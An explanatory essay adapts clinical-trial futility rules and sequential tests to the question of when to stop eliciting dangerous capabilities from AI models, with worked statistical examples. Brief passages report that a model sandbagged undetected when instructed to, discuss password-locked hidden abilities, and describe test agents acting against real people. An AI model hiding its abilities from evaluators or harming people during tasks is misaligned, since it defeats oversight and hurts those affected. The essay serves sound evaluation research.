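# Clinical-Trial Futility Rules as a Model for Ending AI Capability Elicitation

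## What is capability elicitation, and why does it need a rule for stopping?

Capability elicitation means getting a trained AI model to show the most it can do. A model's first answer is often a poor guide to its abilities. It may fail a task when a tester simply asks for the answer, but complete it when allowed to run code, check the output and try again. People who test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make a biological weapon or break into computer systems, therefore spend much of their effort on elicitation.

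The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, describes the usual techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Testers write prompts that push the model to plan or to split a task into parts. They give it tools, such as a command line or internet access. They generate many answers and keep the best one. They build an agent scaffold, which is software that runs the model in a loop so it can act, look at the result and revise, or they have several copies of the model criticise each other's work. They can also raise the budget of time and computation, often counted in tokens, the fragments of text a model processes. Finally, they can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the kind of task in question. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* treats fine-tuning for one specific capability as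 a separate family of methods from prompting and scaffolding.

AISI cites research in which elicitation improved a model's performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

### What developers do with a null result

Several large AI developers, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have published safety frameworks that name capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the developer must add safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body, explains how testing feeds into these frameworks. A developer may start with a quick comparison. If a new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks than an older model the developer has already judged safe, the developer may stop there. Otherwise, the developer tests for particular skills that experts regard as bottlenecks,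 such as guiding a novice through laboratory work. If no bottleneck remains, the developer can simulate a large part of the attack and measure how much the model helps. At any of these stages, a null result, meaning the test finds no sign of the capability, supports the conclusion that the model needs no extra safeguards.

A 2026 case shows how much can depend on elicitation. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic assessed whether the model crossed a threshold it calls CB-2. A model crosses it if it can stand in for the few world-leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a novel chemical or biological weapon. After automated tests and probing by experts, Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 falls short. The experts found few new ideas in its output and a good deal of poor judgment. Anthropic still kept some restrictions on dual-use biology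 that it does not apply to its weaker models.

OpenAI took the opposite approach with its Astra model. In August 2026, before it had finished testing, the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the top level of cyber capability in its framework. Because of this doubt, it tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new controls. Four weeks later, in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that the model met the threshold.

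### Why "we tried and it failed" is weak evidence

Elicitation has no natural end, because after any failed attempt a tester can write another prompt, add a tool or double the budget. Each of these takes expert time and computing power, and may delay a release. Testing can also cause harm. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes a cyber evaluation in which AISI gave agents internet access, as an attacker would have, and some of them took sustained action against real people. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations until it had tightened its controls. Someone therefore has to decide when to stop testing, and that person may well work for a company with a launch date to meet.

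The decision to stop testing says little about a model's limits unless people know how hard the testers tried. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, describe an early example. On a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error. A later effort, Project Naptime, gave the same model a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% with a single attempt at each and 100% with several. Treating the first score as the model's limit would have underestimated it by a factor of twenty.

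Nobody knew the right answer in advance in that example, but the researchers in *The Elicitation Game* did, because they used models whose hidden abilities a password unlocks. On multiple-choice questions, prompting techniques brought out the hidden ability, but activation steering, which alters a model's internal signals while it runs, did not. A tester who used only steering would have reported a null result even though the model had the ability.

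Budgets raise the same problem in current practice. One of Anthropic's automated tests for Mythos 5.1 asked the model to predict and design RNA sequences, with a two-hour limit on tool use and one million tokens per attempt. The model matched top human performers. An outside assessment, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, objected that the human participants had received perhaps two to ten times more resources, and asked Anthropic to show how scores change as the budget grows. The reviewers agreed with the overall CB-2 finding but could not tell whether this test had drawn out the model's best performance. Anthropic's own results give some support to this concern. In a second version of the test, Anthropic supplied graded reports from an earlier model's attempts and allowed 24 hours and two million tokens, and Mythos 5.1 improved on every metric.

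*Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, argues that a claim about what a model can do applies only to one testing configuration unless it includes an account of the elicitation. A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do this in tests, the model did so undetected.

Researchers disagree about how far elicitation should go. Barnett and Thiergart hold that evaluations can establish only a lower bound on what a model can do, because no principled method exists for telling whether testers have drawn out everything. Redwood Research is more hopeful about one kind of risk, misuse by people. For that risk, testers need only be at least as capable as the people they stand in for, even if they don't find everything the model can do. A team of 100 full-time contractors probably outmatches the lone terrorists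 who might try the same thing. Barnett and Thiergart accept that this could work in principle but doubt that current evaluations come close. On both views, the value of a null result depends on the effort behind it, which seems right. A failed attempt becomes useful evidence once the testers can say what they tried, how often, and whose effort they meant to match.

### The medical precedent

A randomised trial gives some patients a new treatment and others a placebo or the standard care, and the organisers work out beforehand how many patients they need. Many trials also schedule interim analyses, in which an independent committee often reviews the data before the trial is complete. A futility rule, set in advance, allows the trial to stop if an interim result is so poor that the trial would probably not show a benefit even if it ran to the end. Stopping spares patients the burden and side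 effects of a treatment that probably doesn't work, and it frees money and volunteers for other studies.

An AI evaluator might want a similar rule, because the evaluator also watches failures pile up while costs mount, and also risks quitting out of impatience. A written rule would state how many failures are enough and how large a risk of being wrong the evaluator has accepted. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that a later Anthropic model had not crossed CB-2, but wanted to know what higher number would have changed the verdict. A written rule would also answer that complaint.

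Clinical-trial futility rules don't fit elicitation perfectly because a trial tests a fixed treatment. An evaluator can come back next month with a better scaffold, and an effect may appear where there was none.

### The vocabulary of testing, and a running example

Suppose an evaluator tests a model on a proxy for a hazardous task, a safe exercise that requires similar skills. Each attempt is a fresh run with the same prompt, tools and budget, and it either succeeds or fails. The evaluator counts the model as dangerous if it succeeds on 5% of attempts or more, and as acceptable if it succeeds on 1% or less. Between those rates, the evaluator could tolerate either verdict.

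These figures are only for illustration, but a rate as low as 5% can matter, because an attacker can try again. At 5% per attempt, 14 attempts give a better than even chance of at least one success. At 1% it takes 69. (This assumes that the attacker can recognise a success, which for some tasks is the hardest part.)

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, a default claim that the data may or may not overturn. Let the null hypothesis here be that the model is acceptable, with a success rate of 1% or less. The evaluator can then go wrong in two ways:

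- A type I error means rejecting a null hypothesis that is true. The evaluator calls an acceptable model dangerous. Statisticians write the probability of this error as alpha.
- A type II error means failing to reject a null hypothesis that is false. The evaluator passes a dangerous model, which amounts to a false clearance. The probability of this error is beta.

Power is the probability that the test detects an effect of a stated size, and equals 1 minus beta. In the example, it is the probability of detecting a model whose true success rate is 5%. Drug trials usually take "no effect" as the null hypothesis, as this example does, though there is a case for reversing this when the effect is a danger.

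A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a policy makes extra safeguards compulsory. The test also has a threshold, the number of successes at which the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis, and calling it a "cut-off" helps avoid confusing the two.

A plan might allow 132 attempts with a cut-off of four successes. A model with a true success rate of 1% would reach four or more successes about 4.4% of the time, so alpha is about 4.4%. A model with a true rate of 5% would have three or fewer successes about 9.9% of the time, so beta is about 9.9% and power is about 90%. No shorter fixed-length plan keeps alpha below 5% and beta below 10%.

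Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, weighs a clean result, in which every attempt fails, by a likelihood ratio. This is the probability of the result if the model is dangerous, divided by its probability if the model is acceptable. A ratio of 1 means the result is no evidence either way, and the closer the ratio is to 0, the more strongly the result favours the model being acceptable. In the running example, the ratio after n failures in a row is (0.95/0.99)ⁿ.

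| Failures in a row | Probability if the true rate is 5% | Probability if the true rate is 1% | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 66% | 92% | 0.72 |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 0.44 |
| 59 | 4.8% | 55% | 0.09 |
| 132 | 0.1% | 27% | 0.004 |

Anthropic sampled eight attempts from each model on the RNA task, though it scored them on a scale rather than as pass or fail. In the running example, eight straight failures are weak evidence, since a dangerous model would produce them two times in three. An evaluator who initially considered success rates of 5% (dangerous) and 1% equally likely would still put the chance of a dangerous model at about 42%. After 59 straight failures, that chance falls to about 8%. But requiring 59 straight failures would reject nearly half of all models whose true rate is 1%, so the longer plan allows up to three successes.

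Rarer dangers are much harder to test for. When Kaur compares a harm rate of 0.1% with one of 0.05%, 520 prompts with no harmful response give a ratio of 0.77, which is weaker evidence than eight failures in the running example.

This arithmetic assumes that the attempts are independent and that the 5% and 1% rates are stable. Kaur points out that such a rate depends not only on the model but also on the elicitation procedure and the scoring rule, among other things. If a bug in the scaffold makes success impossible, all 132 attempts will fail, and we learn no more from them than from one attempt.

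Even with a sound set-up, the plan of 132 attempts does not specify what an evaluator should do if the first 60 attempts all fail. A model with a true success rate of 5% has about a 4.6% chance of starting with 60 failures, and nearly half of the models that do so would produce four or more successes in the remaining 72 attempts. Stopping after those 60 failures and clearing the model therefore raises beta from 9.9% to about 12%.

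## How can a trial check its data early and keep its error rates?

Clearing a model early raises beta, because a dangerous model gets an extra chance to pass. Similarly, testing several times whether a drug works raises alpha, because each test is another chance for luck to make an ineffective drug look effective. Early checks are safe only if the investigator accounts for them when calculating the error rates, and statisticians have developed several ways to do that.

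### What repeated looks do to a 5% test

Suppose an investigator compares two equally good treatments five times, each time adding another fifth of the patients, and announces a difference as soon as one comparison is significant at the 5% level. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, puts the chance of a false positive at 14%. The chance is 8% with two comparisons, 19% with ten and 37% with a hundred.

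Five separate trials would produce at least one false positive 23% of the time. Five looks at one trial would do so a little less often, because each look includes the patients from the earlier ones and the results therefore tend to agree.

The overlap in data between looks doesn't protect against false positives if the investigator never stops looking. The usual test statistic, z, is the difference between the groups divided by its standard error, and a single test at the 5% level calls a result significant if z is beyond 1.96 in either direction. If the treatment has no effect, the difference shrinks towards zero as patients accumulate, but so does the standard error, so z keeps fluctuating. If the looks continue indefinitely, z is certain to pass 1.96 in one direction or the other.

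Forbidding early looks wouldn't work either. Peto and colleagues (1976), in *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation*, thought that only an investigator with "superhuman willpower or completely chaotic records" could run a trial for years without checking which way it was going. In Pocock's survey of 40 cancer trials, investigators had looked at interim results in 33, and 22 of the 38 who answered a question about stopping rules had none.

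### Wald's sequential test

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, proposed fixing the amount of evidence in advance instead of the number of observations. In the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), the tester updates the likelihood ratio after every observation and stops when the ratio crosses one of two limits.

In the running example, the ratio starts at 1. A success is five times as probable at a 5% rate as at a 1% rate, so each success multiplies the ratio by 5. Each failure multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. The evaluator calls the model dangerous if the ratio rises to an upper limit B, clears the model if the ratio falls to a lower limit A, and otherwise runs another attempt.

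The limits follow from the error rates, and Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test* gives the argument in symbols. Every sequence of results that ends at the upper limit is at least B times as probable if the model is dangerous as if it is acceptable, because the ratio has reached B. A dangerous model reaches that limit with probability 1 − beta, and an acceptable model does so with probability alpha. Summing over all the sequences shows that 1 − beta is at least B times alpha, so alpha is at most (1 − beta)/B. The same reasoning at the lower limit shows that beta is at most A × (1 − alpha). Wald therefore set B at (1 − beta)/alpha and A at beta/(1 − alpha).

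These inequalities would be equalities if the ratio always landed exactly on a limit. Usually it overshoots a little, which tends to make the real error rates lower than the targets. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010), a survey of methods for checking computer systems by running them many times, notes that the two real error rates can never add up to more than the two targets. It cites a test with targets of 20% and 10%, which had error rates of about 17.5% and 8.2% in 10,000 simulated runs.

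With both errors set at 5% in the running example, B is 0.95/0.05 = 19 and A is 1/19, or 0.053. The evaluator can turn these limits into a simple chart before the first attempt:

| Successes so far | Call the model dangerous if they came within | Clear the model after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 72 attempts |
| 1 | – | 112 attempts |
| 2 | 8 attempts | 152 attempts |
| 3 | 48 attempts | 192 attempts |
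| 4 | 88 attempts | 232 attempts |

With no successes, the evaluator accepts the 1% rate after 72 failures. Each success raises the number of failures needed by about 39.

After 60 straight failures, the ratio is 0.084, still above the lower limit of 0.053, so the evaluator continues testing. With a beta of 10%, as in the plan of 132 attempts, the lower limit would be 0.105 and 55 straight failures would have been enough to stop. Stopping at 60 spoiled the fixed plan because that plan uses up nearly all of its allowed beta at the final count, and any earlier stop adds error beyond that. The SPRT can stop at 55 because it accounts for early stops from the start and makes up for them by running longer when the results are mixed.

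### How much the SPRT saves

A fixed plan with both error rates at 5% needs 181 attempts and clears the model if four or fewer succeed. With the sequential probability ratio test (SPRT), the evaluator needs about 113 attempts on average if the true success rate is 1%, and about 79 if it is 5%.

These averages follow from the logarithm of the ratio, which rises by 1.61 with each success and falls by 0.041 with each failure. The lower limit is −2.94 on this scale. If the true rate is 1%, the logarithm falls by about 0.025 per attempt on average, so a typical run should take about 2.94/0.025, or roughly 119 attempts, to reach the limit. The true average is a bit lower, mainly because about 3% of runs end at the wrong limit, and those runs tend to end early.

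Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with error rates as low as the SPRT's needs fewer observations on average, whichever of the two hypotheses is true.

Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026), in *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, calculated the saving for an idealised, continuous stream of data. When the two error rates are equal, the SPRT cuts the average sample by 36% to 75%, and the saving grows as the error rates get stricter. With both error rates at 5%, the saving is 51%. The upper end is mostly theoretical, since a 70% saving would require error rates of about two in ten million. If the two error rates are unequal, the saving can almost disappear for whichever hypothesis takes longer to confirm. An evaluator who needs a very low rate of false clearance but can tolerate more false alarms may therefore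 save less than half the work.

The theorem also covers only the two rates that the tester chose, here 1% and 5%. If a model's true rate is between them, the evidence doesn't favor either one for long. In the running example, the test would take roughly 160 attempts on average at a true rate of 2.5%. In some other tests, the average for in-between rates is higher than the fixed plan's number of attempts. There is also no limit on how long a single run can last.

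In practice, people therefore cap the number of patients in the test. gsDesign's *Binomial SPRT*, a guide to software for planning trials, describes a new treatment that might cause serious rashes. About 4% of patients would get one without the treatment, and a rate of 10% would be unacceptable. The investigators check the treated patients as results come in, up to a maximum of 75. If none of the first 25 has a rash, or only one of the first 40, they can rule out the 10% rate. Because of the cap, the trial can end before the results cross either limit, which leaves the question open.

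This holds only while the success rate stays the same, so an evaluator who replaces the scaffold after 40 failures can't count those failures towards the 72.

### Why medicine prefers a few planned looks

Pocock knew of no cancer trial that had successfully used a fully sequential design. The methods of the time assumed that patients entered in matched pairs, that doctors saw each result immediately, and that somebody watched the data constantly. In a cancer trial, a tumour might take weeks to respond, and the hospital might take months to report the response.

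A trial gains little from checking its data more than a few times. Pocock considered a trial with 90% power to detect a difference of half a standard deviation, which needs about 168 patients if the investigators look only once. If the treatment works, the trial needs an average of 115 patients with five looks and 117 with a look after every pair of patients.

Interim results can also change how investigators behave. If they see that a treatment is slightly ahead, some may leave the trial, and others may quietly take patients off the treatment they think is worse. If they see no difference, some lose interest. Pocock suggested that only a small committee should see the interim results, and that it should keep them private until they justified stopping the trial.

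An AI evaluator can often check the results after every attempt with almost no extra work, because a computer can score each attempt as soon as it finishes and there are no patients to wait for. When human experts have to grade each attempt, checking only a few times is more practical, as it is in a trial. Interim results may also need to be kept secret, as in a trial, because a team that knows a model is six failures away from clearance has less reason to think of a better prompt.

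### Pocock and O'Brien-Fleming boundaries

A group-sequential design has a fixed number of interim analyses, with a stopping boundary at each. Efficacy boundaries, the kind most people learn first, set how strong an interim result must be before the investigators can stop and declare that the treatment works.

Pocock's boundary requires a result to reach the same critical value of z at every look. For five looks and an overall false-positive rate of 5%, that value is 2.41, which corresponds to a significance level of 1.58% at each look. Pocock applied this rule to a lymphoma trial in which 23 of 67 patients responded to a two-drug combination and 31 of 59 responded to a three-drug one. The difference would have been significant in a single test, with a p-value of about 0.04. It was not significant under the five-look rule, and Pocock judged it interesting but inconclusive.

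O'Brien and Fleming's boundary is very strict early and relaxes later. At look k of five, the critical value is 2.04 × √(5/k). DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, give both sets of values, along with formulas for how much of the 5% each approach has used up by a given point:

| Look | Pocock critical value | O'Brien-Fleming critical value | Alpha used so far, Pocock type | Alpha used so far, O'Brien-Fleming type |
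|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.41 | 4.56 | 1.5% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 2.41 | 3.23 | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 2.41 | 2.63 | 3.5% | 1.1% |
| 4 | 2.41 | 2.28 | 4.3% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 2.41 | 2.04 | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Emerson, Kittelson and Gillen (2005), in *Frequentist Evaluation of Group Sequential Clinical Trial Designs*, point out that the O'Brien-Fleming rule amounts to requiring the same gap in deaths between the two groups at every look. They describe a 1,700-patient trial of an antibody for sepsis, whose sponsors hoped to cut deaths from 30% to 23%. With five looks, the required gap for a trial of that size would be about 37 deaths. The sponsors would have expected a gap of about 12 after the first fifth of the patients, so the trial could stop that early only if the antibody worked far better than they hoped.

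Pocock's rule makes it easier to stop early than O'Brien and Fleming's does, but it makes the last look harder to pass, so a trial needs more patients to keep its power. O'Brien and Fleming's final value of 2.04 is so close to 1.96 that the extra looks reduce power very little. Early patients may also differ from later ones, which is a reason to distrust early results. Anderson, Zhao and colleagues report in *Some group sequential trials from industry over the last 30 years* (2023) that regulators often prefer the O'Brien-Fleming approach in the large trials that companies run to get a treatment approved.

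Efficacy boundaries help only when the treatment works. In Pocock's five-look example, a trial of a useless treatment nearly always runs to its maximum of about 203 patients, 20% more than the single-look trial needs. Investigators who want to stop such a trial early also need a futility boundary.

### Spending alpha

These boundaries assume that the looks come at equal intervals and that the investigators know in advance how many there will be, but trials don't always meet these conditions. The Beta-Blocker Heart Attack Trial compared the drug propranolol with a placebo in 3,837 patients, and its monitoring board planned seven looks with O'Brien-Fleming boundaries. At the sixth look, z was 2.82, above the critical value of 2.23, and after much discussion the board stopped the trial almost a year early. Critics later pointed out that the board had scheduled its meetings by the calendar, so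 the number of new deaths varied from one meeting to the next. They also asked what would have happened to the error rate if the board had called an extra meeting.

Lan and DeMets introduced the alpha-spending function, which specifies how much of the total alpha the investigators may have spent by each information fraction, the share of the planned data that they have collected. The O'Brien-Fleming type allows 2 − 2Φ(1.96/√t) by information fraction t, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At each look, the investigators calculate the critical value that uses exactly the newly available alpha. They have to choose the function beforehand, but not the number or dates of the looks.

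This flexibility soon proved useful in a trial of drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats. The board found that the drugs were causing unexpected harm and stopped the trial with less than 10% of the expected events. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* (Ciolino, Kaizer and Bonner, 2023) describes a Brazilian trial of a procedure that removes clots from stroke patients. The plan allowed stopping for benefit a quarter of the way through if the one-sided p-value was below 0.0125. The p-value was 0.004 with results from 174 of a planned 690 patients, so the investigators stopped enrolling.

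Someone could try to abuse a spending function by adding looks at the data when the results get close to the boundary. DeMets and Lan cite work showing that the most determined abuse can double the false-positive rate. With the commonly used functions, though, even deliberate attempts raised the rate no more than could reasonably happen by accident.

### Tests that allow a look at any time

Alpha spending still needs a planned total, because the information fraction is the share of that total collected so far. An evaluator who doesn't know how many attempts the budget will allow can use an anytime-valid test, which keeps its error rate no matter when the tester stops.

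Many such tests use e-values, which are statistics that are never negative and whose average is at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Brannath and Fischer (2026) explain in *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* that a tester can multiply e-values together as the data arrive and reject the null hypothesis once the product reaches 1/alpha. If the null hypothesis is true, the chance that the product ever reaches 1/alpha is at most alpha, by Ville's inequality.

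The test works like a series of bets. In the running example, a gambler starts with $1 and bets everything on each attempt. A success multiplies the money by 5, and a failure multiplies it by 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. If the model's true success rate is 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 5 + 0.99 × (0.95/0.99) = 1, so the game is fair. A gambler who quits on reaching $20 still holds no more than $1 on average, so the chance of reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20, no matter how often the gambler checks the balance.

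Those multipliers are the likelihood ratios from the SPRT. Brannath and Fischer note that the SPRT without its lower limit is an anytime-valid test. Dropping the lower limit raises the upper limit only from 19 to 20, so two successes must come within seven attempts instead of eight for the evaluator to call the model dangerous.

To clear a model, the evaluator can bet the other way. The null hypothesis is now "the rate is 5% or more", and the evaluator's money is multiplied by 0.2 after each success and by about 1.04 after each failure. The bet reaches $20 after 73 straight failures, one more than the SPRT requires. If the evaluator clears the model only when the bet reaches $20, the chance of clearing a dangerous model is at most 5%, whatever rule the evaluator uses to decide when to stop.

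Brannath and Fischer also show that e-values are formally equivalent to adaptive trial designs, in which investigators may change features such as the sample size partway through. Trial designers try to use the whole 5% error allowance to give a treatment the best chance of passing. E-value tests often leave some of it unused, but they let an evaluator who runs out of money with a product of 12 report that result and later multiply in the e-values from new attempts. The new attempts must still test the same hypothesis, and attempts with a changed scaffold may not.

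*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) covers cases where the tester keeps changing the approach. The auditor looks for a failure mode, a kind of input that makes up at least a set share of all inputs and on which the AI system scores below a threshold. The auditor uses earlier results to decide where to look next. The method tests two null hypotheses. The first is that no failure mode exists, and rejecting it shows that the system is unreliable. The second is that the auditor's own search will find a failure mode within a budget of m cases, and rejecting it means the system has passed the audit.

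Zhou and colleagues tried this on a system that extracts facts about patients' lives from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but as little as 58% of the time for some of its 28 categories of fact. Their adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories and needed fewer cases to expose them than auditors with a sampling plan fixed in advance.

However, they prove that no anytime-valid test can usefully pass a system before the auditor has used the whole budget of m cases, because the next case might still reveal a failure. The strength of the evidence from a pass also depends on the auditor. In simulations where the system did have a failure mode, auditors with a fixed sampling plan often passed it. A pass is evidence that no failure mode exists only if the auditor is good enough to find any failure mode eventually, and even then the proof holds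 only in the limit of an ever-larger budget.

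## How is a futility boundary calculated?

A futility boundary is the interim result at or below which a trial may stop. *Choice of futility boundaries for group sequential designs with two endpoints* (Schüler, Kieser and Rauch, 2017) describes two main ways to set one. The first is to estimate the chance that the trial will still succeed and recommend stopping when that chance gets too low. The second is to design the boundary together with the rest of the trial, so that early stops use up only a set share of the allowed type II error.

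### Conditional power

Conditional power is the probability that a trial will end in a significant result, given the data so far and an assumed effect in the data to come. Suppose investigators plan a trial with a one-sided alpha of 2.5% and 90% power. Halfway through, z is 0.5, so the treatment looks slightly better than the placebo. The formula is:

conditional power = Φ( [z√t + θ(1 − t) − c] / √(1 − t) )

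- z is the interim test statistic, here 0.5.
- t is the information fraction, here 0.5.
- c is the critical value at the end of the trial, here 1.96.
- θ (theta) is the average z that complete trials would produce if the assumed effect were real. With 90% power, the planned effect corresponds to θ = 1.96 + 1.28 = 3.24.
- Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The first half of the trial has contributed 0.5 × √0.5 = 0.35 to the final z, so the second half must contribute 1.61 to reach 1.96. If the planned effect is real, the second half will add 3.24 × 0.5 = 1.62 on average, just above the 1.61 needed, so the conditional power is about 51%.

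The investigators could instead assume that the treatment will keep performing as it has so far. Then θ is z/√t = 0.71, and the second half will add just 0.35 on average. The final z would fall short by 1.25 unless chance made up the difference, so the conditional power is about 4%.

The same data give 51% or 4%, depending on what the investigators assume about patients they haven't seen yet. The 51% relies on the planned effect, which the data have already made doubtful, because a halfway z of 0.5 or less would occur less than 4% of the time if that effect were real. The 4% treats a rough estimate as exact. The estimated effect is 22% of the planned one, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −64% to 107%, which includes both no benefit and the full planned effect.

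The gap is even wider in the running example, where the evaluator plans 132 attempts and calls the model dangerous if four or more succeed. After 60 straight failures, the conditional power is 49% if the true success rate is 5%, 0.6% if it is 1%, and zero if the evaluator assumes the observed rate of zero will continue. An evaluator who extrapolates the observed rate would find further testing futile if the first attempt failed.

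### Predictive power

Predictive power is the average of conditional power over all possible effects, rather than its value at one chosen effect. The investigators start with a prior, which weights each effect by how plausible it seemed before the trial. They update these weights with the interim data, then use them to calculate the average.

With a flat prior, which treats all effects as equally plausible beforehand, the formula simplifies to Φ( [z/√t − c] / √((1 − t)/t) ). In the example, this gives Φ(0.71 − 1.96), or about 10.5%. The result is higher than 4% because it allows for the chance that the treatment works better than the first half suggests.

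Predictive power still depends on an assumption, the prior. If the investigators centre their prior on the planned effect and give it as much weight as the data so far, the predictive power rises to about 24%. In the running example, a flat prior over all success rates from 0% to 100% gives a predictive power of about 8% after 60 failures. But with that prior, the evaluator starts out believing there is a 50% chance that the model succeeds on more than half of its attempts, which is a strange belief about a hazardous task.

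Emerson, Kittelson and Gillen often met collaborators who wanted to know whether a trial that stopped early might have reached the opposite conclusion if it had continued. In *On the Use of Stochastic Curtailment in Group Sequential Clinical Trials* (2005), they write that they responded by showing how much the answers conflict under different assumed effects and priors, and that no group of collaborators ever asked again. They prefer to judge a futility boundary by its effect on the trial's power and average size, which investigators can calculate before the trial starts.

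### Stochastic curtailment

Investigators turn conditional power into a stopping rule by choosing a level, often 10% or 20%, below which they will stop the trial. Lan, Simon and Halperin introduced this method in 1982 and called it stochastic curtailment.

Ordinary curtailment means stopping when the result is already certain. In the running example, if the first 129 attempts all fail, the evaluator can stop, because the last three can't produce four successes. Stochastic curtailment means stopping when the result is nearly certain. Suppose the evaluator clears the model as soon as a model with a 5% success rate would have a 20% chance or less of still reaching four successes:

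| Successes so far | Clear the model after |
|---|---|
| 0 | 86 attempts |
| 1 | 102 attempts |
| 2 | 116 attempts |
| 3 | 128 attempts |

Stopping early makes clearing a dangerous model more likely, but Lan, Simon and Halperin showed that the increase is limited. At least 80% of the dangerous models cleared early would have passed the full test anyway. At most 20% are therefore new mistakes, which can raise the original beta by at most a quarter. The plan's beta of 9.9% can rise to at most 12.4%, and the actual figure is 12.2%. But testing a model with a 1% success rate takes about 100 attempts on average instead of 132.

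The limit holds only if the evaluator calculates conditional power for the 5% rate that the test is meant to detect, not for the observed rate. Likewise, the limit is not guaranteed in a clinical trial if investigators use the observed effect. The next table applies a 20% rule to the trial with 90% power, assuming one look at the halfway point and no early stopping for benefit.

| Assumption about the data to come | Stop if z is below | Chance of stopping if the treatment is useless | Chance of stopping if the planned effect is real | Power lost |
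|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned effect | −0.36 | 36% | 0.4% | less than 0.1 points |
| Flat prior (predictive power) | 0.79 | 79% | 6.7% | 3.0 points |
| Current trend | 0.97 | 83% | 9.2% | 4.7 points |

A protocol's rule to stop "if the chance of success falls below 20%" could therefore mean any of three quite different boundaries. Biogen used a 20% rule when it stopped two trials of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab in 2019.

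The z column also shows why Emerson and colleagues think the scale used to define a boundary matters little. Any rule based on conditional power, predictive power, the p-value or the number of deaths corresponds to a value of z at each look. How often the rule will stop a trial of a useless treatment or a good one matters more.

### Beta spending

In the other approach, a trial stops for futility when the interim data give enough evidence against the effect the investigators hoped for. Emerson and colleagues point out that this mirrors an efficacy boundary, which stops a trial when the data give enough evidence against "no effect". Pampallona and Tsiatis published group-sequential boundaries of this type in 1994, and other statisticians later developed beta-spending functions.

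A beta-spending function divides the type II error among the looks, much as an alpha-spending function divides the type I error. At each look, the investigators set the boundary so that, if the treatment has the planned effect, the chance of the result first falling below the boundary equals the newly available beta. Over all the looks, including the last, these chances add up to the total beta.

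If the same trial has a total beta of 10% and one interim look at the halfway point, an O'Brien-Fleming type of function spends 2.0% of beta at that look and leaves 8.0% for the end. This puts the futility boundary at a z of about 0.26. A Pocock type of function spends 6.2% at the halfway point, which puts the boundary at about 0.92. With a z of 0.5, the trial would continue under the O'Brien-Fleming type and stop under the Pocock type.

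Adding a futility boundary to a trial lowers its power, so investigators who want to keep 90% power must recruit more patients. In this example, they need about 2% more with an O'Brien-Fleming-type boundary and about 15% more with a Pocock-type boundary. The Pocock type also stops 82% of trials of useless treatments halfway through, compared with 60% for the O'Brien-Fleming type.

These calculations limit the risk of wrongly stopping a trial only if the treatment's effect is at least as large as planned. If a treatment has two-thirds of the planned effect, the current-trend rule in the table would stop its trial 29% of the time, compared with 9% for the full planned effect. In *Optimality criteria for futility stopping boundaries for group sequential designs* (2020), Li, Herrmann and Rauch therefore recommend planning the trial around the smallest effect that would matter to patients, rather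 than the effect investigators expect. For an AI evaluator, the equivalent is the lowest success rate that would be dangerous.

### Choosing how much power to lose

Investigators often choose a futility boundary with little justification, according to Li and colleagues. A common choice is to stop if the one-sided p-value is above 0.5, meaning that the treatment looks worse than the comparison. The trial-planning software ADDPLAN uses this value by default, while other packages, such as nQuery and PASS, use beta spending.

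If a treatment is useless, its interim p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a boundary of 0.5 stops only half of the trials of useless treatments. According to Schüler and colleagues, a boundary of 0.8 reduces power very little but often fails to stop a trial when the effect is small or even harmful, while a boundary of 0.2 can reduce power a lot and end trials over small departures from what the investigators planned for.

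Both teams suggest fixing two limits in advance, one on the total loss of power and one on the chance of stopping when the treatment has the planned effect. The best boundary is the strictest one that respects both limits. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a trial that compared patients' quality of life two years after two different operations for chronic pancreatitis. They imagine a version with 140 patients, 80% power and a look at the halfway point, and set both limits at 5%. The trial should then stop if the halfway p-value is above 0.33, which would end two-thirds of such trials early if the new operation were no better.

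The two limits can't be derived mathematically, so choosing them requires a judgement about tradeoffs. A sponsor who expects to test many drugs might accept losing five percentage points of power to free up money for the next one, but patients with a rare disease and only one candidate drug may not. Li and colleagues note that if the resulting boundary stops too few useless trials, investigators can reasonably relax the limits a little.

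### Binding and non-binding boundaries

Investigators must obey a binding boundary for the trial's error rates to hold, but they may override a non-binding one.

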